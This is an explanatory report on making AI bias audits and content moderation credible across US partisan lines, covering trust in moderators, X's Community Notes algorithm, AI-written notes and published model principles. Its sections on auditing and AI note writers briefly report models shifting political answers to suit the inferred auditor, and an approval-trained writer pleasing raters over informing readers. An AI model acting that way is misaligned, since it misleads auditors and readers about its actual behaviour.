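Both governments settled on less ambitious rules that focus more on disclosure. This avoids some of the argument about where the political middle is, because a company can publish its system prompt or selection rates without an official first deciding whether they are fair. But New York's law shows that a duty to disclose achieves little if employers can decide it doesn't apply to them. Under the federal rules, a company can give an agency every document the budget office lists, but people outside the government, whether conservative or liberal, may not see any of them.

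## Whom do people accept as a judge when the decision goes against them?

When Americans imagine a content moderation decision they disagree with, they accept it more readily from a panel of experts than from an algorithm or the head of the company. They accept it about as readily from a jury of 30 ordinary people who have passed a knowledge test, and Republicans prefer this jury to the experts. But people's opinion of a judge depends more on whether they agree with the decision than on who the judge is.

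### Fair procedures and unwelcome results

Procedural justice is the study of whether people think a process is fair, separately from whether they like its result. Tyler and a co-author, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural fairness into fair decision-making, which includes giving people a voice and staying neutral, and fair treatment, which includes trust and respect. The theory offers some hope for settling partisan disputes, because Democrats and Republicans who will never agree on a result might still agree on how to reach it.

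People sometimes accept a court's decision even when it goes against them. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, in which the US Supreme Court decided the disputed presidential election of 2000. Half the country had wanted the other result, yet Americans complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably suffer.

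Tom Tyler, a psychologist now at Yale, tested the theory in two telephone experiments, each with 502 people in the San Francisco Bay area. In the first, described in *Governing amid Diversity* (Tyler, 1994), participants gave their opinion on federal aid to hospitals that perform abortions, then heard about an imaginary committee of Congress that had considered the question. Tyler varied whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it held open hearings or met in private, and whether it recommended allowing or ending the aid.

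A balanced committee and open hearings both made the process seem fairer and made people more willing to vote for a member of Congress who supported the recommendation. A second experiment, about job training for Black Americans, had the same result. In both experiments, fair procedures raised that willingness by similar amounts among people who liked the recommendation and people who didn't.

The main objection to the theory is that people call a process fair when they like its result, and Tyler's figures partly support this objection. People who agreed with the recommendation found the same procedure fairer. In the abortion experiment, agreement explained almost as much of the variation in fairness ratings as the committee's balance did. For willingness to vote, agreement explained about eight times as much of the variation as the open hearings did, and twelve times as much as the balance.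 Tyler acknowledges that agreement was the main direct influence.

Voting is a hard test of whether fair hearings win acceptance, though, because someone who opposes a policy has a good reason not to vote for its supporters even if the hearings were fair. But *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports similar results from two survey experiments that measured acceptance directly. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

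Tyler also surveyed the participants in the second experiment about the real Congress. Those who thought it neutral felt more obliged to obey federal laws, while those who thought its decisions favoured people like them did not feel detectably more obliged. This is only a correlation, and people who already respect Congress may be more likely to call it neutral. More usefully for partisan disputes, liberals and conservatives gave similar weight to neutrality when judging whether Congress made decisions fairly.

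Tyler contrasts this with earlier work by Kenneth Rasinski, who found that liberals judged the fairness of policies by equality and conservatives by merit. Americans divide in a similar way over equal impact and equal treatment algorithms, so they may find it easier to agree that a referee should be neutral than to agree on which result is fair.

People still have to agree on who is neutral. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) argue in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* that expecting bias plays a key role in how people react to an authority from another group. A Republican who expects an auditor to favour Democrats may put little trust in the auditor's procedures.

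### Nine judges for a disputed post

The most detailed evidence on which judges people accept comes from *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025). In July and August 2023, the researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans who should decide whether a post is "harmfully misleading". Each person rated 20 imaginary judges, supposing each time that they disagreed with the judge's decision. The researchers chose this condition because people who like a decision have little reason to question who made it.

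Participants said whether they would be satisfied with the judge handling the decision, whether they could trust it, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether platforms should use it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The researchers averaged the five answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The table shows the ratings of each judge in its most basic form, which for experts was a panel of three who didn't discuss the post, and for laypeople was a jury of three who didn't discuss it and hadn't had to pass a test.

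| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company, such as Mark Zuckerberg | 2.79 |
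| Coin flip | 2.78 |

People had no more confidence in the head of the company than in a coin flip, and only slightly more in an algorithm. They rated a politically balanced jury almost half a point higher than a jury of the platform's users, but well below subject experts and fact-checkers.

Martel and colleagues also varied how the juries worked. Increasing a lay jury from three members to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 added nothing. Requiring jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also raised the rating. Letting members discuss the post raised the rating of subject experts by 0.16 points, and that of most other panels by a similar amount. Discussion made almost no difference to the rating of the politically balanced jury of three, perhaps because people expected its members to argue, or wondered how three people could represent two parties equally.

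A feature that makes a jury more acceptable may not make it more accurate. Martel and colleagues note that the evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. Groups sometimes do better when members judge independently, because weaker members then have less influence on the rest.

A lay jury with all three improvements (30 members, a test and discussion) scored 4.21 if it was nationally representative and 4.15 if it was politically balanced. These scores match those of subject experts who didn't discuss the post. Experts who did discuss it scored slightly higher, at about 4.33, but the best lay juries did as well as these experts when participants had to choose between two judges. The expert panels always had three members, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer 30 experts to 30 laypeople.

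Even the highest-scoring judges were rated only slightly above neutral. The experiment shows which judges meet the least resistance from people who disagree with them, but none of the nine came close to winning those people over.

### Which judges each party accepts

Republicans rated every kind of expert panel lower than Democrats did, and the gap was wider for fact-checkers than for subject experts. Republicans still rated fact-checkers and subject experts above all other judges in the basic comparison. Republicans' ratings of lay juries, algorithms, company heads and coin flips were similar to Democrats' ratings.

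Once lay juries had all three improvements, Republicans rated them above experts who discussed the post, while Democrats still preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally, at 4.01 and 3.98.

Republicans seem to doubt experts for reasons other than their knowledge, since the test raised Republicans' ratings of most lay juries. Martel and colleagues suggest the problem may be who the experts are. Someone who thinks most fact-checkers are liberals can still want a juror to know how to check a source. Polls that find bipartisan support for independent experts, such as Fathom's *New Poll* on AI governance, therefore don't show which experts each party would accept.

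The results also bear on Meta's 2025 decision to end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained of "too much censorship". Martel and colleagues question whether the change reflected what even Meta's right-leaning users wanted. Their data only partly support that doubt. Republicans preferred fact-checkers to three untested laypeople, but they preferred a large, tested jury to experts. They might also accept fact-checkers as judges and still want Meta to act against fewer posts.

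The experiment didn't specify what kind of mistake the judge had made. Republicans generally want platforms to remove less, so a Republican may have imagined experts labelling a harmless post, while a Democrat may have imagined them missing a dangerous falsehood. Some of the party difference in the ratings could therefore reflect the mistakes people expected from each judge.

### Impartial, but not accepted

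Pan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on specific posts and decisions. They recruited 93 American Facebook users through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person saw four real posts, drawn from nine that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers had picked posts that divided opinion in an earlier survey.

For each post, the researchers randomly chose both whether to say that Facebook had removed it or left it up and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented. Their answers to five questions, similar to those Martel and colleagues later used, added up to a score from 5 to 25.

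The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The researchers had expected the jury to do best because it is more democratic. Differences among the algorithm, the jury and the contractor were too small to detect, and the expert panel's lead over the contractor could also be due to chance.

Participants then compared the four directly. The table shows the share who named each one. Some totals slightly exceed 100% because a few people named more than one.

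| Who decides | Most impartial | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 9% | 14% | 35% |
| Algorithm | 51% | 30% | 34% |
| Expert panel | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Jury of users | 18% | 28% | 27% |

Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, distinguishes impartiality from legitimacy. Participants often said an algorithm has no beliefs or agenda. But half of those who trusted it least said it lacked human understanding, and some of its supporters wanted people to check its decisions or hear appeals.

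Tormala and Lu found that AI has a reputation for impartiality, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make people accept it as a judge. Both moderation experiments are somewhat dated on this point, because they described a generic algorithm and most participants had little experience of AI systems that can explain a decision. People might accept a current chatbot more readily, or object to it more strongly if they think it leans left.

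Whether people agreed with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores. One of the five questions asked how satisfied people were with the judge's handling of the decision, which is close to asking whether they agreed with it. However, Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed each question separately.

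An expert panel didn't clearly soften the effect of losing either. Agreeing with the decision raised the score by about the same amount for all four judges. People who disagreed with an expert panel rated it higher than they would have rated an algorithm, but still far lower than people who agreed with it did. Martel and colleagues removed the influence of agreement by telling everyone to imagine disagreeing, so their results compare judges only among people imagining a loss.

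### Serving on a jury

In most research on moderation juries, participants imagine a jury. Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, set up real ones with politically engaged Reddit users. Nineteen liberals and 12 conservatives completed the study. In small groups that shared their politics, they discussed political posts by text chat. They had six minutes for each case, and any penalty had to be unanimous.

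Liberal and conservative jurors generally thought the process was fair. When asked whether it was a legitimate use of a platform's power, the typical liberal answered "somewhat" and the typical conservative "a little". The paper's highlights present this difference as a finding, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.075), and the group was too small to establish it. The answers are still plausible, because a conservative could think that a jury treated everyone fairly and also believe that a platform shouldn't remove political posts.

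The jurors had also made the decisions themselves, so their opinions show little about how people view a jury that has ruled against them. Six jurors worried about biased moderators, and some wanted a wider range of views than their one-sided groups provided.

The liberal juries removed six posts and the conservative juries removed two, whereas Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72 posts from the same two collections. The comparison is rough because the jurors reviewed only the borderline half of each collection, and several said they needed clearer rules. But it suggests that replacing the judge can greatly change the decisions. People may therefore favour a jury because they expect it to rule their way. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, some participants assumed that experts would be liberal and that juries would tolerate more harmful posts.

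### From one post to a whole AI system

A bias audit can also give people an unwelcome answer, such as that a chatbot they distrust is fair. The low ratings for company heads probably carry over to these audits. *Independent Evaluations*, by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, calls independence crucial to public trust in AI evaluations. It cites a comment that letting developers certify their own software is a clear conflict of interest. Loffredo and Stewart similarly found in experiments that the choice of auditor matters in election audits, which also judge a whole system.

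In Martel and colleagues' ratings, companies and algorithms are among the least accepted judges, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests for political slant combine the two. People may accept a company's test more readily if the company publishes its questions and code, because outsiders can then repeat the test. None of the moderation experiments offered participants that option.

The preference for experts is harder to apply. Martel and colleagues gave the example of health professionals judging medical claims, where the relevant expertise is obvious. Statisticians similarly have the skills to check whether hiring software rejects more women than men. No profession has equivalent expertise for auditing a chatbot's political slant, since knowledge of politics doesn't establish where the neutral point lies. One of Pan and colleagues' participants asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

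A large, politically balanced jury might suit that problem better, because ordinary readers can say whether an answer seems slanted to them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall relied on more than 10,000 such readers, who didn't discuss the answers as a jury would. But a jury can read a whole Facebook post and only a tiny sample of a chatbot's answers. Somebody has to choose the questions and the scoring rule first, and if the company does, a balanced jury may not reassure anyone.

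The evidence can also depend on the auditor because a chatbot, unlike a post, can change its answers to suit the person it appears to be talking to. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the prompts auditors usually use, but that part of that lean reflected what the models inferred about who was testing them. If Republican auditors wrote the questions in their own words, the models might give more conservative answers. Republicans might then accept the audit more readily, even though the chatbot would still lean left when other people used it.

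## Does requiring agreement across political camps make moderation more credible?

On X, formerly Twitter, a correction appears under a post only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Americans trust these corrections more than plain warning labels, apparently because the corrections explain what is wrong with the post. But about nine in ten proposed corrections are never published, and those that are published still appear more often on Republicans' posts than on Democrats'.

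Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes without meeting one another. An algorithm then picks the notes to publish by bridging, a decision rule that gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree than to a simple majority.

### How the algorithm chooses a note

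Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a threshold that a large enough group of like-minded people could reach alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the rule that replaced it. The algorithm predicts each person's rating of each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

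The general average reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how lenient a particular person is. The positions lie on a single axis, and the algorithm estimates them from the ratings, without data on who is a Democrat or a Republican. It places people who like the same notes near each other. The predicted rating goes up when a rater and a note are on the same side, because the product of their positions is positive, and goes down when they are on opposite sides.

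The note term is the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint cannot explain. A note appears under the post if its term is at least 0.40, counts as "not helpful" if its term is -0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" if its term is in between. While fitting the model, the algorithm penalises large rater and note terms five times as heavily as large positions, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever possible.

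Suppose the general average is 0.3 and all raters are equally lenient (a rater term of 0). Left-wing raters have a position of -1 and right-wing raters have a position of +1. Each of two notes gets ratings from ten people, nine of whom find it helpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
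| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Note's position | -0.5 | -0.1 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Published |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0 for a right-wing one, which matches their actual ratings. It predicts 0.5 for someone in the middle. For Note B, the predictions are 1.0 for the left-wing rater, 0.8 for the right-wing one, and 0.9 for someone in the middle. The penalties would reduce the two note terms to roughly 0.17 and 0.52, but the result would be the same. The old rule would have passed both notes.

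Note A might still be accurate. The algorithm's only evidence of a note's accuracy is people's ratings, so it cannot distinguish an accurate note that one camp rejects from a slanted one.

The original version ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped people whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and malicious people, but they can also exclude someone who often disagrees with the majority for good reasons.

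The core of the method has changed little. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same formula and thresholds, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's official version still has only one axis. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists safeguards X has added around this core, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to collect more ratings before a promising note is published.

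X also releases the code and the ratings, so a conservative or a liberal who suspects it of suppressing notes can check whether it followed its own rule. Most moderation systems don't allow this. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

### Do both camps trust the notes?

The most direct test of bridging came from Twitter's own researchers. In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen by versions of the bridging algorithm with notes chosen by simpler methods. Republicans rated the bridging algorithm's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely.

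In a second survey, in April 2022, notes chosen by the final algorithm reduced agreement by 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes at least somewhat helpful. Bridging thus seems to have broadened the notes' appeal, mostly among Republicans, without reducing it among Democrats.

An independent experiment suggests that the explanation in a note affects trust more than who wrote it. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw an unexplained flag on each misleading post, attributed to either expert or community fact-checkers. Others saw a real note from X that explained the problem. Converted to a 0–100 scale, average trust was 59 for the expert flags, 57 for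 the community flags and 63 for the notes.

So participants trusted ordinary users slightly less than experts when neither gave a reason. Both Biden and Trump supporters trusted the notes more than the expert flags, but the increase depended on whose side the misleading post favoured:

| Misleading post | Increase among Biden supporters | Increase among Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the participant's side | 6.4 points | 2.3 points |
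| Politically neutral | 7.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Favoured the other side | 4.5 points | 4.0 points |

Compared with expert flags, notes raised trust least among Trump supporters reading a correction of a post that favoured their own side, which is where platforms have the most trouble being believed. The overall gain was larger among Biden supporters, so replacing flags with notes would raise trust in both camps but slightly widen the gap between them.

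Drolsbach and colleagues didn't test an explanation written by experts, which might have done as well as the notes or better. They also didn't compare a note that participants knew both camps had approved with an identical note that only one camp had approved. According to its title, *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones do. The case for bridging is therefore mostly that it selects notes both sides can tolerate. It is unknown whether people trust a note more because both camps had to approve it.

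Community Notes reduce engagement with the posts they appear on. When Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others, those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites later research which found that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears.

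### Partisan volunteers

The volunteers themselves are far from neutral. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarises a study of the Birdwatch pilot by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a tweet by a Republican as one by a Democrat. Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check the other side. Ratings of notes were just as partisan:

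| Rater | Found Democrats' notes helpful | Found Republicans' notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

With ratings like these, a simple majority vote would mostly measure which party had more volunteers.

But partisan motives don't necessarily produce bad corrections. People who want to embarrass their opponents may look for posts that are actually false. As Rand put it, the two sides would in effect be policing each other. The researchers gave professional fact-checkers 57 tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed in 86% of cases. The test was lenient because one fact-checker's agreement was enough, but it suggests that most of the targets were reasonable.

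### Why Republicans' posts still get more notes

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg justified the move away from professional fact-checkers by saying that they were biased against Republicans. If bias had caused Republicans' higher rate of sanctions, a system that needs Republican agreement should have removed most of the gap. Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and found that the gap remained.

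| | On Democrats' posts | On Republicans' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that raters approved | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of all approved notes | 30% | 70% |

Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts. After the algorithm had applied its test, the ratio was 2.3.

A larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts passed than of those on Democrats' posts. This is evidence against the objection that Democrats might dominate the volunteers and spend their time attacking Republicans, as the Birdwatch pilot suggests they would. Such attacks should have led to many weak notes on Republicans' posts, which right-wing raters would have blocked, so a smaller share would have passed. Republicans also didn't simply post more, since Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394. Republicans' share of the posts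 with approved notes ranged from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

This weakens the claim that biased moderators cause the whole difference, but it doesn't prove that the ratio of 2.3 measures how much misinformation each party shares. Volunteers choose which posts to write notes about, and fair ratings can't make up for notes that nobody wrote. The middle of the axis also depends on who takes part, so a different group of volunteers could change which notes pass.

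Conservatives could still think the results are unfair. Renault and colleagues studied what the system did and didn't examine what Republicans thought of it. A Republican who sees mostly Republican posts with notes attached may conclude that X is biased, especially if he doesn't know how the rule works.

### Most notes never appear

Requiring agreement across political camps makes a note credible, but it also means that few notes are published. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that only around 10% of proposed notes on X get published. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, give similar figures for notes written by people. Among those with at least ten ratings or a final verdict, raters approved 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, while about 80% remained undecided.

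Disagreement blocks some notes, but many others fail because too few people rate them. More than half of all undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for approval.

Delay is a second problem, because a note can't help people who have already read the post. In June 2026, half the posts in X's feed for AI note writers with the strongest demand for notes were more than ten hours old when they arrived, before the AI had written anything. X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism that the system was slow, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

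A more basic difficulty, which Wojcik and colleagues foresaw, is that the system can't publish a note on a divisive subject if hardly anyone on one side will approve it. In an extreme case, it would only be good at choosing notes on trivial subjects. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data from X, similarly concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit what it can do about harmful or polarising posts.

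NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked false claims about the 2026 American midterms and found that 93.1% had no visible Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had been corrected. NewsGuard decided which claims were false, so people who distrust professional fact-checkers may question its list, but a few disputed entries could not explain such a high percentage.

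In Renault and colleagues' study, about a third of the posts on which volunteers proposed notes were political, and some of those notes passed. When a note doesn't pass, the system hasn't always failed. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 passed. Republicans may have written hundreds of weak notes about a president they disliked, or Democrats may have blocked accurate ones. We can't tell which from the totals, and supporters of each party will probably choose the explanation they prefer.

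### Rating in groups

Ratings are harder for an organised group to manipulate under bridging than under a majority vote, because a hundred accounts with the same rating history all have the same position on the axis and can't supply agreement from the other side. But the group could have some accounts rate like conservatives and others like liberals for a while, then use both to approve the same note. Blocking a note is easier, since the group can pose as one camp and withhold that camp's approval.

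Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, identify a related weakness. Once the basic model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence, however careful they are. They propose a version that also accounts for the quality of ratings. X's search for accounts that rate together addresses part of the problem, though a group that knows about the search can try to avoid it.

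### Meta's version

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its fact-checking programme continues outside the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note can be up to 500 characters long, must link to a source, and is published only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. New ratings can remove a published note, but its status becomes final after two weeks. Notes carry no penalty, so a post with a note can spread as widely as before.

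By September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States and had published over 50,000 notes. More than 200 million people in the country saw a note in July. Mündges calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and doubts that volunteers will keep writing if their notes never appear. The figures also don't measure whether the notes were accurate or whether people believed them.

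Coverage seems low. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Instagram's notes reached just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. After the midterms, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that volunteers had added notes to politicians' posts but sometimes used them for purposes other than fact-checking.

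Meta is now testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, with a view to ending professional fact-checking there too. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, said notes were not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking and urged Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The method may also work less well in those countries. X developed and tested it in the United States, where a single left-right axis describes political disagreement well (*Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, 2025). In a country with several parties divided over religion or region as well as economics, people who agree across that axis may still share a bias on another.

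Meta hasn't matched X's openness either. It says it is still working on how best to share information about how the system works. Until it does, people have to take Meta's word that published notes had support from opposing camps.

### Approving text written by AI

X already uses bridging to approve text written by AI. In September 2025 it opened Community Notes to AI writers, though human volunteers still rate every note. Miller and colleagues report that the largest AI writer, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of approved ones in June 2026, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Since AI writers arrived, the number of notes approved each day has risen by 86%.

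The Community Writer first picks posts that seem likely to receive an approved note. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on what past raters found helpful, research each post and draft notes. Other models then reject drafts that are unlikely to pass or have poor sources. After a note goes to the volunteers, another model tracks the ratings from each side of the axis and from the middle. It can delete the note after as few as three ratings if the note seems certain to fail.

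Volunteers evidently find many of these notes acceptable, and they can see on the rating form that an AI wrote them. But a system that learns from approval can learn to please raters instead of informing readers, just as a chatbot can win trust by hedging. Choosing promising posts and quickly deleting unpopular notes saves volunteers' time, but it may also steer the AI away from the subjects the parties disagree on most. Miller and colleagues compare AI and human notes by topic but not by the party of the post's author, so their results don't show whether the AI corrects both sides evenly.

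They also found that 42% of posts with an approved note had only AI notes, and suggest that people saw no need to write another. Some may have given up because the AI had already written one. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

No lab or auditor appears to have used bridging to approve a political bias test or a chatbot's ordinary answers. Bridging could improve on averaging readers' opinions. The Stanford and Dartmouth study of chatbots used an average for each model's slant score, so if liberals thought an answer leaned right and conservatives thought it leaned left, their ratings could cancel out and make the answer look neutral. Under a bridging rule, the same answer would fail because neither camp had called it fair.

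The rule would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to notes. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to give some reply when a user asks about abortion, even when no answer has support from both camps. Training a model only on answers that both camps support could also make it leave out accurate information, and so could training away every perceived slant.

Bridging could be easier to use for approving the questions in a bias test, because an auditor can leave out any question that only one camp considers fair. But the disputed questions may be the ones on which a model's slant matters most. People in both camps could also approve every question and still disagree about the scoring, which made a big difference in the re-run of the Washington Post's test.

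## How can labs, auditors and regulators make bias mitigation credible to both sides?

The most promising measures let people who distrust a company check its work or help decide how to judge it. None has a strong record yet. Researchers have rarely tested whether these measures raise trust among both Democrats and Republicans, so much of the case for them comes from related evidence and from what went wrong in early attempts.

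### Choosing a kind of neutrality

A company can't keep a promise that its chatbot is neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings by people with opinions, and a model that is balanced on average can still give slanted individual answers.

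The paper describes eight approximations, each with a cost:

| Approximation | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | It may withhold something people need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Stating the current school budget can sound like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
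| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't adapt to what a user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what the user already believes |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
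| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

Some approximations of political neutrality conflict. A chatbot can't mirror each user's politics and also treat all users alike, so a company has to say which approximation it wants before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Anthropic's paired prompts mostly test for uniform neutrality, while the Washington Post checked whether each answer gave both sides, which is closer to reasonable pluralism.

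Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label". It would show a model's leanings on economic, social and other issues, and describe possible causes, including the training data and the people who rated the model's answers. Each country would have its own label. They leave open who would decide what goes on it, which is probably where the parties would disagree.

### Publishing the aim and the reasons

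Some companies already publish principles describing how they want their models to behave. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the main alternative, training a model on thousands of separate choices by paid raters.

The labs' current documents on model behaviour are less specific than they could be. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic made a similar change in January 2026, when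 it replaced a list of short principles with a long constitution that explains its reasons.

Explaining the reasons for a rule helps people see that it has a purpose other than helping one party. But a general value such as "care" is harder to check than a rule. Anyone can test whether a chatbot gives both parties' arguments on tax bills by asking it about several, but two people can read the same answer and disagree about whether it showed care.

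Publishing a principle also doesn't prove that the model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained on written principles follow individual principles. A company could provide some of this evidence by publishing a few sample answers and a test result beside each principle that concerns politics. A conservative who doubts the company could then look for cases where the chatbot breaks a rule, without having to agree with the rule.

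### Letting the public write the principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, tried letting the public help choose a language model's principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first to be fine-tuned on principles that the public had chosen together.

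The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had at least heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, including one about prioritising marginalised communities and another about protecting free speech. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and proposals that training couldn't carry out, leaving 275 statements.

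Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 90% of group A and 85% of group B support a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is above the effective cut-off of 0.723, so it goes into the constitution. A statement supported by 98% of group A and 60% of group B scores 0.588 and is left out, even though about 85% of all participants support it.

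*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The smaller group can block a statement, as in the second example, but people who are in the minority within both groups cannot.

A more serious problem for partisan trust is that nobody recorded participants' parties. The two groups may have borne little relation to party affiliation. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". Participants did mostly agree with one another, but we can't tell from the data whether Republicans agreed with Democrats.

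The agreement may also have been easy to reach. One principle asked for responses "as unbiased and objective as possible", which hardly anyone would vote against. People who support it can still disagree about what an unbiased answer on immigration looks like, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about how to apply a principle they share. They also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict.

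The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same, to see what difference the principles made. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities.

The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On a test of whether answers rely on stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories, such as disability. Its answers were also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to the opinions of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The models didn't measurably differ in which groups they resembled most.

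Public input was therefore associated with a smaller group disparity but no detectable change in the direction of political slant. Both models are old, and the researchers didn't ask Democrats or Republicans whether they would trust the public's model more. Anyone repeating the exercise could easily add that question, record participants' parties, and require majorities in each party to support a principle.

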